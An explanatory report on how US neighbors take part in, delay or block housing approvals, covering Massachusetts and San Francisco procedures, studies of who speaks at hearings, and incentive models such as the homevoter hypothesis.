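# Neighborhood participation rights and the power to block housing

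## How do neighbors get a say over new housing?

Cities and towns in the United States decide most of what people may build on private land, using powers granted by their states. Many let neighbors comment on a proposed project before officials decide on it, and challenge the decision afterward. These rights apply to shops, bus lanes and backyard decks as well as homes. Much of the argument over these rights is about housing, because homes are scarce and expensive in many American cities and because the people who speak at hearings are not typical of the public.

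The rules vary by state and often by town. Massachusetts has detailed statewide requirements for notice and appeal, and San Francisco has long had an unusually broad right of objection. The steps are easiest to see in a single case, such as a developer who wants to replace one house in a Massachusetts town with a twelve-apartment building.

### Zoning and the boards

Zoning is the local law that divides a town into districts and sets what owners may build in each, including whether they can build houses, apartments or shops, how tall the buildings can be, how far back from the street they must sit, and how many homes can go on a lot. If the district allows twelve apartments and the plans meet every written rule, the project gets by-right approval, which means officials must approve it without a hearing on whether anyone wants the building. If the plans break a rule, or if the district allows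 apartments only with a board's consent, the project goes through discretionary review, where approval depends on what officials think of that particular project. This review usually involves a project hearing, a public meeting where people may speak for or against the development.

A developer on the discretionary route normally asks for a special permit or a variance. A special permit allows a use that the zoning accepts in principle but leaves to a board's judgment in each case. A variance exempts the owner from a rule. The San Francisco Planning Department's *Public Hearings* page lists setback distances and the rules about backyards and open space as common examples.

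In Massachusetts, these requests go to the planning board or the zoning board of appeals, small panels made up mostly of local residents. For *Who Participates in Local Government?*, Einstein, Palmer and Glick collected minutes from both kinds of board in 97 cities and towns around Boston. One or both boards reviewed every housing project that the local code did not permit by right, from a family's accessory apartment to developments with hundreds of units.

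### The by-right route

On this route the developer takes the plans to the town's building inspector, who checks them against the zoning and the building code and issues the permit if they comply. California lawyers call such a permit ministerial, which the state's supreme court defines as one where the official exercises little or no personal judgment about the wisdom of the project (Elmendorf 2024, *Lawyering Cities Into Housing Shortages*).

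Neighbors can still take part earlier, at the public hearing a town must hold when it writes or amends its zoning. They can also appeal the permit once the inspector has issued it, but they have to show that the inspector misapplied the rules. They can't win by arguing that the building is too big for the street if the rules allow that size. State legislatures can expand by-right building over a town's objections. Section 3A of the Massachusetts Zoning Act, *Chapter 40A*, requires cities and towns in the Boston transit authority's region to have at least one district where owners can build multifamily housing by right.

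Opponents can also go to court over whether a project qualifies for fast-track approval. San Francisco's planners have fast-tracked a large apartment project on the site of a Safeway supermarket in the Marina district. Redmond (2026), in *Marina Safeway lawsuit will be a key test of the Wiener-Yimby agenda*, presents the suit against it as a test of whether a project with serious toxics problems can be fast-tracked without environmental review.

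### The discretionary route

Suppose the zoning allows apartments in this district only by special permit. The neighbors' first chance to take part comes when the town gives notice of the hearing. Under *Mass. General Laws c.40A § 11*, the town must publish the notice in a local newspaper in each of two successive weeks, starting at least fourteen days before the hearing, and post it in the town hall for at least fourteen days. It must also notify the "parties in interest" by mail or electronically. These include the abutters, meaning the owners of adjoining land (local officials also use the word loosely for owners very near the site). They also include the owners directly across the street and the abutters of the abutters if they are within 300 feet of the site's property line. The town must notify all these owners even if their land is in the next town.

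The names come from the property tax list, which records owners. The landlord of a small apartment building next door therefore gets a letter, even if the landlord lives in another state, but the tenants generally do not. Tenants may speak at the hearing, but they have to learn of it from the newspaper, the town hall or a neighbor. In San Francisco, where the Planning Code requires notice to neighbors, letters go to owners within 150 feet and, "to the extent practical", also to occupants.

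At the hearing, the developer presents the plans and members of the public respond. Local rules set how long each speaker gets. Under the San Francisco Planning Commission's *Notice of Hearing & Agenda* (2016), an individual had up to three minutes, while an organized group of opponents with at least three speakers could apply for a ten-minute block to match the developer's. Public comments can also affect a later lawsuit. In California, a court may limit anyone who challenges a permit to issues someone raised at the hearing or in writing beforehand, so opponents who expect to sue have good reason to put every objection on the record.

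The board can continue the hearing to a later date, perhaps to wait for a traffic study or new drawings. Under the San Francisco Planning Commission's *Notice of Hearing & Agenda* (2026), commissioners who receive a request for a continuance may accept the proposed date, choose another or hear the item immediately. A 35-unit building at 22 Franklin Street was on the commission's calendar for January 21, 2016, and came back ten weeks later, on March 31. In Massachusetts, according to the Town of North Reading's *How often will an abutter get a certified mail notification*, abutters get only one letter, before the first hearing. To learn the next date, they must attend the hearing or contact the planning office. A case that runs over several hearings therefore favors people who can follow it closely.

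A continuance also postpones the start of the ninety days that a Massachusetts board has to decide on a special permit, according to guidance from the Town of Hamilton (2016). The developer and the board can agree in writing to extend the deadline, and the developer may well agree because the board could otherwise vote no. If the board misses the deadline without such an agreement, the developer gets the permit by default.

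The board can vote to approve the twelve apartments, refuse them or approve them with conditions, such as a lower roof, a fence or more parking. Neighbors can therefore bargain for changes without defeating the project, and Einstein and colleagues note that neighbors sometimes extract concessions directly from developers. State law can narrow the board's choices. Elmendorf explains that California's Housing Accountability Act limits cities' power to reject a project or reduce its density on subjective grounds, but leaves them free to attach other discretionary conditions.

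If the Massachusetts board approves a project, it must file its decision with the town clerk within fourteen days and mail notice to the parties in interest and to everyone at the hearing who asked for it. Opponents then have twenty days from the filing to appeal in court. Only a "person aggrieved" by the decision can sue, but courts have presumed that abutters qualify, leaving the developer to rebut the presumption. However, the Massachusetts Legislature's statute on court appeals allows a judge to order a plaintiff who challenges an approval to post a bond of up to $250,000 against damages and costs.

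A variance that is appealed does not take effect until the appeal has failed. A special permit can take effect while an appeal is pending, but a developer who builds before the appeal is decided risks having a court reverse the permit and order the work undone.

### Discretionary Review in San Francisco

In San Francisco, a neighbor can ask the city's Planning Commission to examine a project that already meets the code, through a procedure called Discretionary Review. Elmendorf notes that in other California cities a building permit for such a project is ministerial, meaning the city must issue it.

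The procedure starts once staff have found that the project complies. They then mail notice to owners and residents within 150 feet and to registered neighborhood organizations, according to the San Francisco Planning Department's *Discretionary Review*, a guide last updated in August 2025. During the thirty-day notice period, anyone can move the decision from staff to the commission by filing a request and paying the fee. The commission typically holds a hearing within twelve weeks. The requester has to show "exceptional and extraordinary circumstances", such as complex topography or an irregular lot that the design standards do not address. The commission can approve the project, refuse it or demand changes. If the developer does not make those changes, staff disapprove the application, according to the department's *Discretionary Review Public (DRP)* page.

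The voting rule for Discretionary Review favors the builder. Under the 2016 procedures, four of the seven commissioners had to vote to take up the review before they could refuse or modify a project, and if that motion failed, the project went ahead as proposed. Conditional use authorizations, roughly San Francisco's version of special permits, had the opposite default, so a failed motion to approve meant disapproval unless another motion passed. A neighbor who loses at Discretionary Review can still appeal to a separate Board of Appeals within fifteen days after the city issues the building permit.

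The legal basis for this power is disputed. The Planning Department cites a section of the municipal code and a 1954 opinion in which the City Attorney urged the "utmost restraint" in using it. The conventional view is that the city charter, which only voters can change, guarantees review of every permit. Elmendorf finds no support for such a guarantee in the charter's text or history. He argues that the city's lawyers invented it in opinions of 1979 and 1981, after San Francisco had turned against development.

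In *Horn v. County of Ventura* (1979), the California Supreme Court held that neighbors have a constitutional right to notice and a hearing before officials grant a discretionary permit that would substantially affect their property. That threshold seems low, since the case concerned dividing a property into four lots. Discretionary permits, unlike ministerial ones, also fall under the state's environmental review law, which allows a further appeal to the city's elected Board of Supervisors.

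Discretionary Review now applies to far less new housing than it used to. Changes that took effect in 2024, including the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 53-24* (2024), exempted much housing from the notice and review procedure except in "Priority Equity Geographies", areas with a high density of vulnerable residents. Elsewhere, under the code as amended through April 2024, the procedure mainly covers work that adds no homes: an extra story without a new unit, a demolition with no net gain in units, or a large expansion of a single house. The San Francisco Planning Department (2023) told state officials that the changes would end almost all commission hearings for code-complying projects outside the equity areas.

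State law has pushed the same way. Two deputy city attorneys, Yang and Pearson (2023), in *Senate Bill 423 (Wiener)*, described the bill as extending ministerial approval to code-complying projects of two or more units. Waldron (2026), in *Things are getting boring at the Planning Commission*, reported that by July 2026 most San Francisco projects could expect ministerial approval, including the 25-story Marina Safeway proposal and a six-story building in the Mission District. The commission had canceled seven of its weekly meetings in three months, though Waldron also points to a shortage of financing. The city has since trimmed the later stages too, with an October 2026 law that limits objections based on shadows and halves the time for certain appeals, according to David (2026), in *Out of the shadows*. A code-complying building of twelve apartments in San Francisco today would probably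 never come before the commission.

### Why governments created these rights

Some of these powers are old, as the 1954 opinion shows, but much of the present system grew out of a reaction to the way American cities rebuilt after the Second World War. Under urban renewal, a federal program that began in 1949, cities bought and cleared whole districts that officials considered blighted. Highway builders cleared others for the interstates. The residents, many of them poor and Black, had little say. City politics in those years heavily favored growth and developers, and Einstein and colleagues describe the later participation rules as an attempt to restrain developers and strengthen neighborhood and environmental interests. President Lyndon Johnson's Community Action Program, part of the Economic Opportunity Act of 1964, helped by giving neighborhoods a formal role in allocating federal money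 for cities.

Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on citizen participation at the federal housing department, published "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" in 1969. It ranks forms of participation on eight rungs by how much power they give citizens, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Consultation is on the fourth rung, and she called it a form of tokenism because officials can listen to people and then do as they like.

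### A right to be heard and a right to refuse

On paper, a project hearing belongs on that fourth rung. Officials have to notify the neighbors and listen to them before deciding. This gives neighbors a right to be heard, but neither Massachusetts nor San Francisco requires their consent for a building to go up. Boards, commissions and courts can refuse a project, but they often decline to. In *Permitting Progress*, a report for the San Francisco policy group SPUR, Fryman and Rosenfield (2026) counted 16,745 projects that opponents could have appealed in 2023. Opponents appealed 37, about one in 450, and won in full or in part on 17% of their appeals. SPUR wants narrower appeal rights. The count leaves out any project that a developer changed or dropped for fear of an appeal.

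Still, neighbors can delay a project. A request for Discretionary Review can hold up a finished application for three months. The San Francisco appeals took four months on average, and an appeal against a Massachusetts variance suspends the variance until the case ends. A neighbor can start any of these without first persuading an official. Delay can kill a project. Neighbors have a practical veto when they can stop or shrink a project through delay, cost or pressure, even though they have no legal power to refuse it.

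## Who speaks at housing hearings, and what do they say?

Neighbors' ability to delay a project would matter less if the people who used it wanted roughly what the rest of the town wanted. Until recently, researchers had little direct evidence on whether they did. They had surveys, election returns and close studies of a few meetings, but no large record of who spoke at hearings and which side they took. They found one in the minutes of local boards in Massachusetts.

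### The Massachusetts minutes

Massachusetts's open meeting law requires every public body to keep minutes that summarize its discussions. Most cities and towns around Boston interpret this as requiring the name and address of each member of the public who speaks. Einstein and colleagues used the minutes of planning and zoning boards in 97 of these places to collect every comment made between 2015 and 2017 on a proposal for more than one home. The sample excludes Boston itself. The places range in population from 4,400 to 183,000, and the average one is 86% white, with a median household income near $98,000.

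The researchers looked up the 3,123 speakers by name and address in the voter file, a database of registered voters that includes their age, sex, party and voting history. They found 2,580 of them and compared them with the other registered voters in the same places, about 1.6 million people. The speakers' average age was 58.7, against 50.9 for the other voters, and 43% of the speakers were women, against 51%. Speakers had been registered at their current address for an average of 17 years, against 12 for other voters, and had voted in half of the elections between 2010 and 2016, nearly twice the rate of other voters. Party made no difference to who spoke. The gaps in age, sex, length of registration and voting remained when the researchers compared people within the same town and accounted for all the traits together.

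The comparison here is with registered voters and leaves out noncitizens and people who never registered. Those people are younger and move more often than the electorate, so speakers probably differ more from residents as a whole than from voters.

The original study is weakest on homeownership, which the voter file doesn't record. The researchers looked up speakers from only one town, Arlington, in the county's property deeds. Renters were 39% of Arlington's population but only 22% of its speakers. That gap is sizable, but it is based on 85 people in one suburb. The article has no figures on individual speakers' race or income.

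For their later book on the subject, the same team matched a slightly larger set of 3,327 speakers to commercial property records and estimated race from names. Einstein, Glick and Palmer (2019) reported in *neighborhood defenders*, a talk to planners from the Boston region, that 3 of 313 speakers had a Latino surname in towns where more than a tenth of the residents were Latino. In Lawrence, which is 75% Latino, 1 of 42 speakers had a Latino surname.

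The clearest figures on ownership come from hearings the same boards held online early in the pandemic. *Still Muted* (Einstein, Glick and colleagues, 2021) matched 798 online speakers to voter and property records. Homeowners' share of the speakers was 25 percentage points higher than their share of voters, and white people's share was 13 points higher. The paper describes these gaps as remarkably similar to those at in-person hearings. The claim that homeowners dominate hearings in eastern Massachusetts therefore no longer depends on evidence from Arlington.

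### What they said about the projects

Of all the comments in the original study, 63% opposed the project under discussion and 14.6% supported it. The other 22.8% were neutral.

Einstein and colleagues had their coders mark a comment as support or opposition if they could detect any hint of either. The coders counted a neighbor who said "I'm worried about traffic" as an opponent, even if that neighbor would have accepted the building with a different driveway. The 63% is therefore the share of comments critical of a project, which must be larger than the share that wanted the board to refuse it. The coders counted questions such as "How will this affect the wildlife?" as neutral, which would understate criticism if, as the researchers suspect, many of them came from skeptics. In reliability checks, the coders always agreed on which side a comment belonged to.

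The figure also counts comments rather than people, so someone who spoke at three hearings on one project appears three times. About 17% of speakers commented at more than one meeting, and those who commented more often were more likely to be opponents. A single contentious proposal can also add dozens of comments to the count, while an uncontroversial one adds none.

The data also include only projects that needed a board's approval because they could not go ahead by right, so it is unknown what neighbors would have said about buildings that could. The researchers acknowledge that perhaps only projects that need an exemption provoke this much opposition. They also excluded hearings on changes to the zoning code itself, where the minutes also record many opponents.

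Opponents' reasons were mostly practical and local. Almost a quarter of opposing comments mentioned traffic and nearly 15% mentioned flooding, often naming specific streets and describing wet basements. Supporters were much more likely than opponents to talk about affordability, which came up in only 3% of opposing comments. Some speakers were very well prepared. Lawyers and architects cited their professional experience, an engineer in Andover criticized a developer's traffic counts in detail, and a man in Foxborough commissioned his own traffic study. Such studies typically cost thousands of dollars.

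Nearly 11% of the opponents invoked "neighborhood character". Many housing advocates hear that phrase as a polite way of objecting to poorer or nonwhite newcomers, and a few comments support that reading. A man in Beverly, which is 83% white, complained that his city was "going to look like Chelsea", whose population is 62% Latino, and asked whether the board could bar tenants with federal rent vouchers from the building. Most comments about character had no such content, though it's impossible to tell from the minutes what people meant. A woman in Dighton thought that a multifamily house would lower the value of the owner-occupied single-family homes around it, a remark about class and money and perhaps also race.

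### Does the age of the crowd explain its mood?

Einstein and colleagues knew both who spoke at hearings and which side they took. Among speakers, age did not predict the side. Sex did not reliably predict outright opposition either, although women were somewhat less likely than men to speak in favor of a project. So although older men are more likely to attend, their views don't seem to explain why hearings are hostile to new housing.

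The traits that predict whether people speak at a hearing differ from those that predict which side they take. A young woman who spoke was about as likely to object as an older man. Replacing some older male speakers with younger women like those who already attend would therefore have changed the testimony little.

The finding describes differences among people who already attend hearings and choose to speak. A thirty-year-old who spends an evening at a zoning board is unusual for her age, and probably came because something about the project bothered her. The finding provides very little evidence about the opinions of thirty-year-olds who stayed home, so it doesn't show that old and young residents feel the same way about housing.

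Some traits did predict which side speakers took, though age did not. Only 19.4% of Democratic speakers supported the project under discussion, but that was more than the 12.8% of Republicans who did. When the team added property records and estimates of race, owning a home and being white both predicted opposition.

It doesn't have enough bearing to account for the lopsidedness. At the online hearings in 2020, where 61% of comments were negative, Einstein and colleagues broke down support by ownership, race, sex and party. It never rose above 21% in any group. Renters who came to these hearings did not, for the most part, come to support the building. (Women leaned toward support online, the reverse of the earlier pattern, which suggests that the differences between men and women are small or unstable.)

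### Hearings compared with the ballot box

None of this shows that the speakers' opinions are unusual, since most people in these towns may also oppose new housing. To find out, Einstein and colleagues used a statewide vote as a measure of wider public opinion.

In 2010 Massachusetts voters rejected a repeal of Chapter 40B, a law that lets developers bypass local zoning in towns where less than 10% of the housing counts as affordable, if at least 20 to 25% of the new homes carry long-term affordability restrictions. In the towns studied, 56% of voters chose to keep the law, and it had majority support in 61 of the 96 towns with results. Support for actual projects at hearings was about 40 percentage points lower. In Cambridge, 80% of voters backed the law, but only 40% of comments backed the housing under discussion. Supportive comments were not a majority in any of the 70 towns with at least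 ten comments.

The researchers consider this a tough test of their argument because earlier studies suggest that people object more to affordable than to market-rate housing. By that reasoning, a vote on Chapter 40B should understate the public's tolerance for new building.

It is still hard to know what the 40 points measure. Voters had to choose yes or no, whereas almost a quarter of the comments were neutral, but leaving out the neutral comments raises support only to about 19%. The vote also took place more than four years before the earliest hearing. The bigger difficulty is that a person can sincerely favor a state law that gets affordable homes built and still object to the four-story block at the end of the street. Einstein and colleagues expect people to do this. Someone who voted for Chapter 40B and then spoke against the project next door adds to the gap but may be typical of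 the town.

The gap therefore reflects both the difference between people who attend hearings and people who don't, and the difference between people's views on housing in principle and their views on a particular building. To separate the two, researchers would have to survey a random sample of residents about the same projects the boards were considering, which the Massachusetts research didn't do.

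When Newton, a suburb of Boston, was rewriting its zoning, its planners worried that the usual meetings drew an unrepresentative crowd. They invited renters, young people, people of color, elderly residents and others to separate focus groups, and 139 people took part. In *Representation in the Housing Process*, Einstein and Palmer compared what these people said about housing density with the comments at an ordinary public meeting in December 2020. The focus groups largely favored more density. At the public meeting, speakers complained that the city was rushing the changes through during a pandemic, and one wanted a vote of taxpayers and homeowners.

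Both sets of people were talking about the same city's zoning, so the difference between a statewide law and a local project explains less of the contrast. This suggests that how a city recruits participants affects which opinions it hears. But the focus groups weren't a random sample of Newton either, since planners chose which groups to convene and residents chose whether to accept. Citywide zoning is also still more abstract than a building next door.

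The officials who hear the comments share some traits with the speakers. Einstein and Palmer gathered data on 932 elected officials and board members in 22 Massachusetts cities and towns and matched 80% of them to the voter file. In the eleven older industrial cities in the sample, 31% of voters lived in owner-occupied homes, compared with 69% of officials. Women were 54% of voters and 30% of officials. If a board in one of these cities is skeptical of a project, the speakers may have persuaded its members, or the members may have already held similar views.

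### City councils in California

The Massachusetts findings come from one metropolitan area with a strong tradition of town government. A much larger study, *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (Martin and Venugopal 2026), uses recordings of 25,414 city council meetings held between 2015 and 2024 in 115 California cities, which contain about half of the state's population. Software transcribed the recordings and separated the voices, and a language model identified the speakers' names and whether they belonged to the city government. The researchers matched about 70% of the public speakers to voter records, and most of those to property records.

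Only about one registered voter in a thousand speaks at a council meeting in a given year. Those who do are on average 4.5 years older than other voters, and the share who are women is 5 points lower. Both gaps are in the same direction as in Massachusetts, but smaller. The racial gap is more pronounced, with non-Hispanic white people making up 62% of speakers and 46% of other voters, a difference of 16 points. By comparison, Census figures put their share of voters in the 2022 election about 7 points above their share of citizens old enough to vote. The software was less successful at matching names it classed as African in origin, so the true gap between speakers and other voters may be slightly smaller. The age, race and sex gaps are in the same direction in nearly every city.

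Homeowners make up 74% of speakers, only 4 points more than their 70% share of other voters. After adjusting for age, race, sex, party, city and year, Martin and Venugopal still find that owning a home raises the odds of speaking by about 14%, compared with about 76% for being white.

Incomplete records may partly explain why the gap is so much smaller than the 25-point gap in Massachusetts. The researchers could link only 58% of voters to a property, and they had less success in the biggest cities, where many renters live. In their data 70% of voters are homeowners, although California's homeownership rate is about 55% according to the Census. The meetings also differed, because city councils deal with budgets, policing and parks as well as buildings, and those subjects may attract people with no property at stake.

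The data give that second explanation less support than one might expect. Homeowners did not make up a noticeably larger share of speakers at meetings with more land use on the agenda than at meetings about infrastructure, which the researchers used for comparison. Their share was lower at meetings with more on housing and homelessness. But these figures cover everyone who spoke at a meeting, not only those who spoke on the land use item, so they could hide a group of owners who came only to speak about one building.

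Land use attracted the most speakers of any subject, with social equity close behind. An agenda entirely about land use would draw an estimated five more speakers than one entirely about infrastructure. On average, 17 members of the public speak at a meeting, so the difference is real but moderate.

Councils also hear from many of the same people repeatedly. Around a quarter of the speakers appeared at more than one meeting in the same city, and they accounted for 62% of all appearances. These repeat speakers are older, whiter and more often male than people who speak once, but they are no more likely to own their homes.

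### Why California's comments look friendlier

Martin and Venugopal also analyzed the content of 96,604 comments on land use. They gave a language model each comment and a description of the issue, and had it score the speaker's support for the outcome with more development from −1 (clear opposition) to 1 (clear support). The average score was +0.14. About a quarter of the comments were strongly favorable and about 14% were strongly hostile.

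This seems to contradict the finding from Massachusetts, where opponents outnumbered supporters by more than four to one. One reason for the difference is that the California count includes developers. The language model sorted speakers only into government and non-government, so applicants and their architects and lawyers all count as members of the public. The researchers point out that the score probably makes ordinary residents look more favorable than they are.

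Strongly favorable comments outnumbered strongly hostile ones by about 11,400 across 7,502 agenda items, or about one and a half per item. By a rough calculation, a developer and one consultant speaking in favor at most of these items would account for the entire difference. Some items had no developer, and nobody has yet counted how many speakers were there on an applicant's behalf. Without that count, we can't tell from the +0.14 which way residents lean.

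The two studies also cover different decisions. The Massachusetts boards judged individual housing projects, while the California category includes many kinds of land use questions that reach an elected council, such as commercial projects and general rules. The +0.14 therefore doesn't show that Californians come to project hearings to support housing, and the 63% opposition around Boston may not hold for every public meeting in the country.

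The arguments are similar in both states. In California, strong opponents of development mentioned traffic twice as often as strong supporters did, and crime more than twice as often. Supporters talked more about affordability. Both sides mentioned parking equally often.

### San Francisco's Planning Commission

San Francisco's Planning Commission is a closer match to the Massachusetts boards, since it considers individual projects. For *NIMBYism as a barrier to housing and social mix in San Francisco*, McNee and Pojani (2021) watched more than 80 hours of video from 20 commission meetings in 2018 and 2019, with around 550 speakers. (NIMBY, short for "not in my back yard", is a label for people who oppose development near them.) They estimated that 65% of speakers were white, compared with 48% of city residents, and that 13% were first-generation immigrants, compared with 35% of residents.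 Men and women spoke in about equal numbers.

The largest group of speakers was between 40 and 60, and few were under 40 or over 70. Older speakers were more likely to oppose development, and often said they wanted to preserve the character of the neighborhood. Many younger speakers supported projects that included affordable homes and opposed projects that didn't. An opponent at a San Francisco hearing may therefore be a renter who thinks the building will be too expensive.

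These observations are weaker evidence than the matched records. The researchers guessed each speaker's age and race from appearance, and immigrant status from accent. They chose meetings to cover a range of topics rather than at random, and they left one large and unusually young evening meeting out of their age comparison. They didn't know where speakers lived. The link they found between age and opposition conflicts with the Massachusetts result. The conflict could reflect a real difference, such as San Francisco's organized movement of young people in favor of building, or it could come from the method, because the same observers judged both speakers' ages and their positions.

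The political scientist Alexander Sahn has used records to study the same commission. *Stacking the Deck* (2022), a summary by California YIMBY, a group that campaigns for more housing, describes an early version of his study that drew on 963 hearings between 1998 and 2022. California YIMBY later reported that Sahn analyzed 40,000 comments and found that the speakers were whiter, older, more politically active and more often homeowners than the general population. People who lived closer to a site were more likely to comment on it. According to Martin and Venugopal, Sahn could match only 48% of speakers to the voter file, so the profile leaves out about half of them. Still, like the Massachusetts data, it shows that homeowners are overrepresented, in a city where about two thirds of residents rent.

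For other states, Einstein and colleagues had only officials' impressions. An alderman in Milwaukee, where housing is far cheaper than in Boston or San Francisco, told them he saw "a lot of regulars" at his meetings, including architects and lawyers, and thought homeowners were overrepresented.

### "Older, wealthier homeowners who block construction"

Critics of project hearings often describe the speakers roughly as older homeowners. Speakers were older on average in both of the studies that matched thousands of them to voter records, by eight years around Boston and four and a half in California. There is strong evidence that speakers are more likely to own homes in eastern Massachusetts, and this is likely true in San Francisco. In California's councils, the difference in homeownership is small and the records are patchy. Critics usually leave out race, though the racial gap in California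 is larger than the homeownership gap.

The claim that speakers are wealthier is an inference, because none of these researchers measured any speaker's income or savings, including McNee and Pojani, who describe the San Francisco speakers as financially stable. The inference is reasonable, since a house near Boston is a valuable asset and few poor people commission traffic studies. In California, participation is also higher in cities with higher incomes and much higher in cities with more college graduates. But this compares cities, and within a rich city the speakers could be richer or poorer than their neighbors. A retired couple who bought decades ago, for example, may own an expensive house but have a modest pension.

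In Massachusetts, speakers mostly objected to the projects under discussion, but a count of comments can't show whether those objections blocked or shrank any project. To find that out, researchers have to follow projects from the hearing to the final decision, as Einstein and colleagues did for one proposal in Cambridge and one in Worcester.

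## Why do opponents come while beneficiaries stay away?

Opponents dominated the Massachusetts hearings even though voters there had backed a law that gets affordable homes built. Part of the reason may be that people have very unequal incentives to show up. Those who expect a building to hurt them often have a lot to lose, while those who would benefit may each gain only a little or not know that the building affects them.

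### The participation condition

Social scientists put this idea in a short formula. A person has reason to take part when

B + D > C

B is the expected benefit of taking part, which is what the person has at stake multiplied by the chance that turning up changes the outcome. C is the cost, such as a free evening, a babysitter's fee or the hours it takes to read the plans. D is the satisfaction of taking part whatever the outcome, such as the feeling of having done one's civic duty.

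The political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook set out this reasoning in "A Theory of the Calculus of Voting" (1968). One vote almost never decides an election, so the expected benefit of voting is close to zero, and the effort of even a short walk to the polls outweighs it. They used D to account for the millions of people who vote anyway. The term is perhaps too convenient, because anyone can explain a surprising turnout afterward by supposing that people enjoyed voting. The condition is more useful for comparing people whose stakes or costs a researcher can measure.

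A speaker at a hearing has a better chance of changing the outcome than a voter does, since few people speak and officials can respond to a single good objection. But some people have much more at stake than others, and the economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) how this affects who acts. When a decision's costs are concentrated on a few people, each of them loses enough to have good reason to act. When its benefits are diffuse, with small gains for many people, hardly anyone acts, even if the gains add up to more than the losses. Beneficiaries can also leave the work to others, because they benefit either way. Olson thought large groups usually needed some extra reward or pressure to make their members act, while small groups could often manage without it.

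### A worked example

Suppose a developer proposes a 100-unit apartment building. All the numbers are invented. The building would cost each of 40 neighbors $5,000 in lost property value and quiet. It would add to the supply of homes, saving each of the city's 20,000 renters $30. It would also be worth $3,000 to each of the 100 households that eventually move in, out of 10,000 now searching for a home. Attending the hearing costs $100 and has a 5% chance of changing the outcome. Nobody enjoys attending, so D is zero.

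| Group | Number | Effect on each | Total effect | Expected benefit of attending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbors | 40 | Lose $5,000 | −$200,000 | $250 |
| Current renters | 20,000 | Save $30 | +$600,000 | $1.50 |
| Households searching | 10,000 | 1-in-100 chance of gaining $3,000 | +$300,000 | $1.50 |

The neighbors attend because the $250 each expects to gain by going is more than the $100 it costs. Nobody else attends, so the board hears from 40 opponents and no supporters, although the building would bring gains of $900,000 and losses of $200,000.

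The renters stay home because their stakes are so small. Even a renter who was certain to decide the matter would spend $100 to save $30. The future residents stay home because they don't yet know they will live in the new housing. If the 100 households knew, attending would have an expected benefit of $150 for each of them, and they would outnumber the neighbors. But at the time of the hearing, each searching household has only a 1% chance of living there. The future residents are absent beneficiaries, people who would gain from a decision but take no part in it. The Urbanist (2025), a Seattle news site, quoted a critic of public meetings who said the people who will benefit from new housing "have not even been identified yet" and may live in another city.

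The gains exceed the losses, so someone could in principle pay every neighbor $5,000 and still leave the other groups better off. Developers and governments often offer money to overcome local opposition, according to *How self-interest and symbolic politics shape the effectiveness of compensation* (Hankinson and de Benedictis-Kessner, 2024). But the renters and searchers are unlikely to raise the money themselves, for the same reasons they don't attend.

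Neighbors, too, need at least a 2% chance of making a difference for attending to be worthwhile, so one who knows that 39 others are going may reasonably stay home. A household three streets away that would lose only $1,000 has an expected benefit of $50 from attending and also stays home. This fits Sahn's finding in San Francisco that people who lived closer to a site were more likely to comment on it.

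The cost of attending also varies. The Urbanist notes that many people at public meetings are retirees or parents whose children have left home, who no longer have to fit their evenings around work or childcare. If attending costs a retired neighbor only $20, a stake of more than $400 is enough to make it worthwhile, while a parent who faces the full $100 needs a stake of more than $2,000. This difference helps explain why speakers are older than other voters, but not why they object. A retired renter who would save $30 still has no reason to go, and among the Massachusetts speakers, age did not predict which side they took.

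The example leaves out the developer, who has more at stake than any neighbor and always attends. The developer wants the building approved, as future residents would, but their interests can differ. For example, a developer might give up some profit by dropping twenty apartments to win over the board, which would deprive twenty households of homes they didn't know they could have had.

It also leaves out the satisfaction of taking part, which must matter because some supporters do come. The renter in the example would attend only if they valued the evening at more than $98.50. Groups that campaign for housing can add to that satisfaction by giving members company and a cause. Satisfaction may also explain the regulars at California's council meetings, who surely don't have thousands of dollars at stake in every item.

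### The homevoter hypothesis

The best-known explanation of why nearby owners have so much at stake comes from the economist William Fischel, in *The Homevoter Hypothesis* (2001). In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Elmendorf said Fischel's is probably the longest-standing and most influential account of housing politics.

Fischel starts from the fact that a house is usually its owner's largest asset. The owner can't spread that risk the way an investor can spread savings over shares in hundreds of companies. Owners can buy insurance against fire, but not against a fall in value caused by what the town permits next door, so they protect themselves through local politics. Fischel called them "homevoters" because they vote with the value of their homes in mind.

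This makes opposition understandable even when a building will probably do no harm. Suppose an owner thinks there is a 90% chance that new apartments won't change the value of the house and a 10% chance that they will lower it by $50,000. The average loss is $5,000, as in the worked example. An investor with a hundred houses in different cities could accept that risk, but a family with one house may fight hard to avoid a $50,000 loss. A study showing that such buildings usually don't affect prices might not reassure them.

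If Fischel is right, people should become more active in local politics when they buy a home, especially when land use is at issue, and the increase should be larger for more valuable homes. Comparing owners with renters can't test this, because owners also tend to be older and richer. Researchers need to follow the same people before and after they buy.

### What changes when people buy a home

Yoder (2020), in *Does Property Ownership Lead to Participation in Local Politics?*, linked property deeds to voter files, campaign donations and comments at city council meetings. The data cover 3.5 million people in Palo Alto, Dallas and Houston between 2000 and 2017, according to Steelman's summary for the American Political Science Association, *Does becoming a property owner motivate individuals to participate differently*. In Palo Alto, people were almost twice as likely to comment at a council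 meeting after buying property as before. Buyers also became more likely to vote in local elections and to donate to candidates.

That doubling presumably starts from a very low rate, since hardly any voters speak at council meetings. The figure also comes from one wealthy city and covers comments on every subject, so it doesn't establish that new owners came to oppose housing. Still, speaking at a council meeting is the same kind of act as speaking at a project hearing, and the doubling suggests that the kind of people who buy homes doesn't fully explain why owners are overrepresented.

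Voting records allow a more detailed test. Hall and Yoder (2019), in *Does Homeownership Influence Political Behavior?*, matched deeds to voter files for more than 18 million people in Ohio and North Carolina. They tracked turnout in local elections from 2001 to 2017 using only Ohio, which holds these elections in odd-numbered years. Their difference-in-differences method compares the change in a buyer's turnout after the purchase with the change over the same period among people who did not buy. The gap between the two changes is the effect of buying if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

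People who never buy may be a poor comparison, so Hall and Yoder also compared buyers only with people who later bought homes at similar prices. A third version matched people who bought in 2008 or 2009 with non-buyers who had the same voting record in the local elections of 2001, 2003, 2005 and 2007. The estimated increase in turnout ranged from 2.7 percentage points in the matched version to 5.1 in the others. Only about 27% of people in the data voted in a typical local general election, so this is a relative increase of roughly 10 to 19%.

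The effect was nearly 4 points larger, almost double, when a zoning question was on the ballot. Of eleven types of local question, zoning produced the largest increase. The effect also rose with the price of the home and was more than twice as large for the most expensive tenth of purchases as for the cheapest tenth. Fischel's account predicts both patterns, but it is hard to see why settling down in a town would make the effect rise with the home's price.

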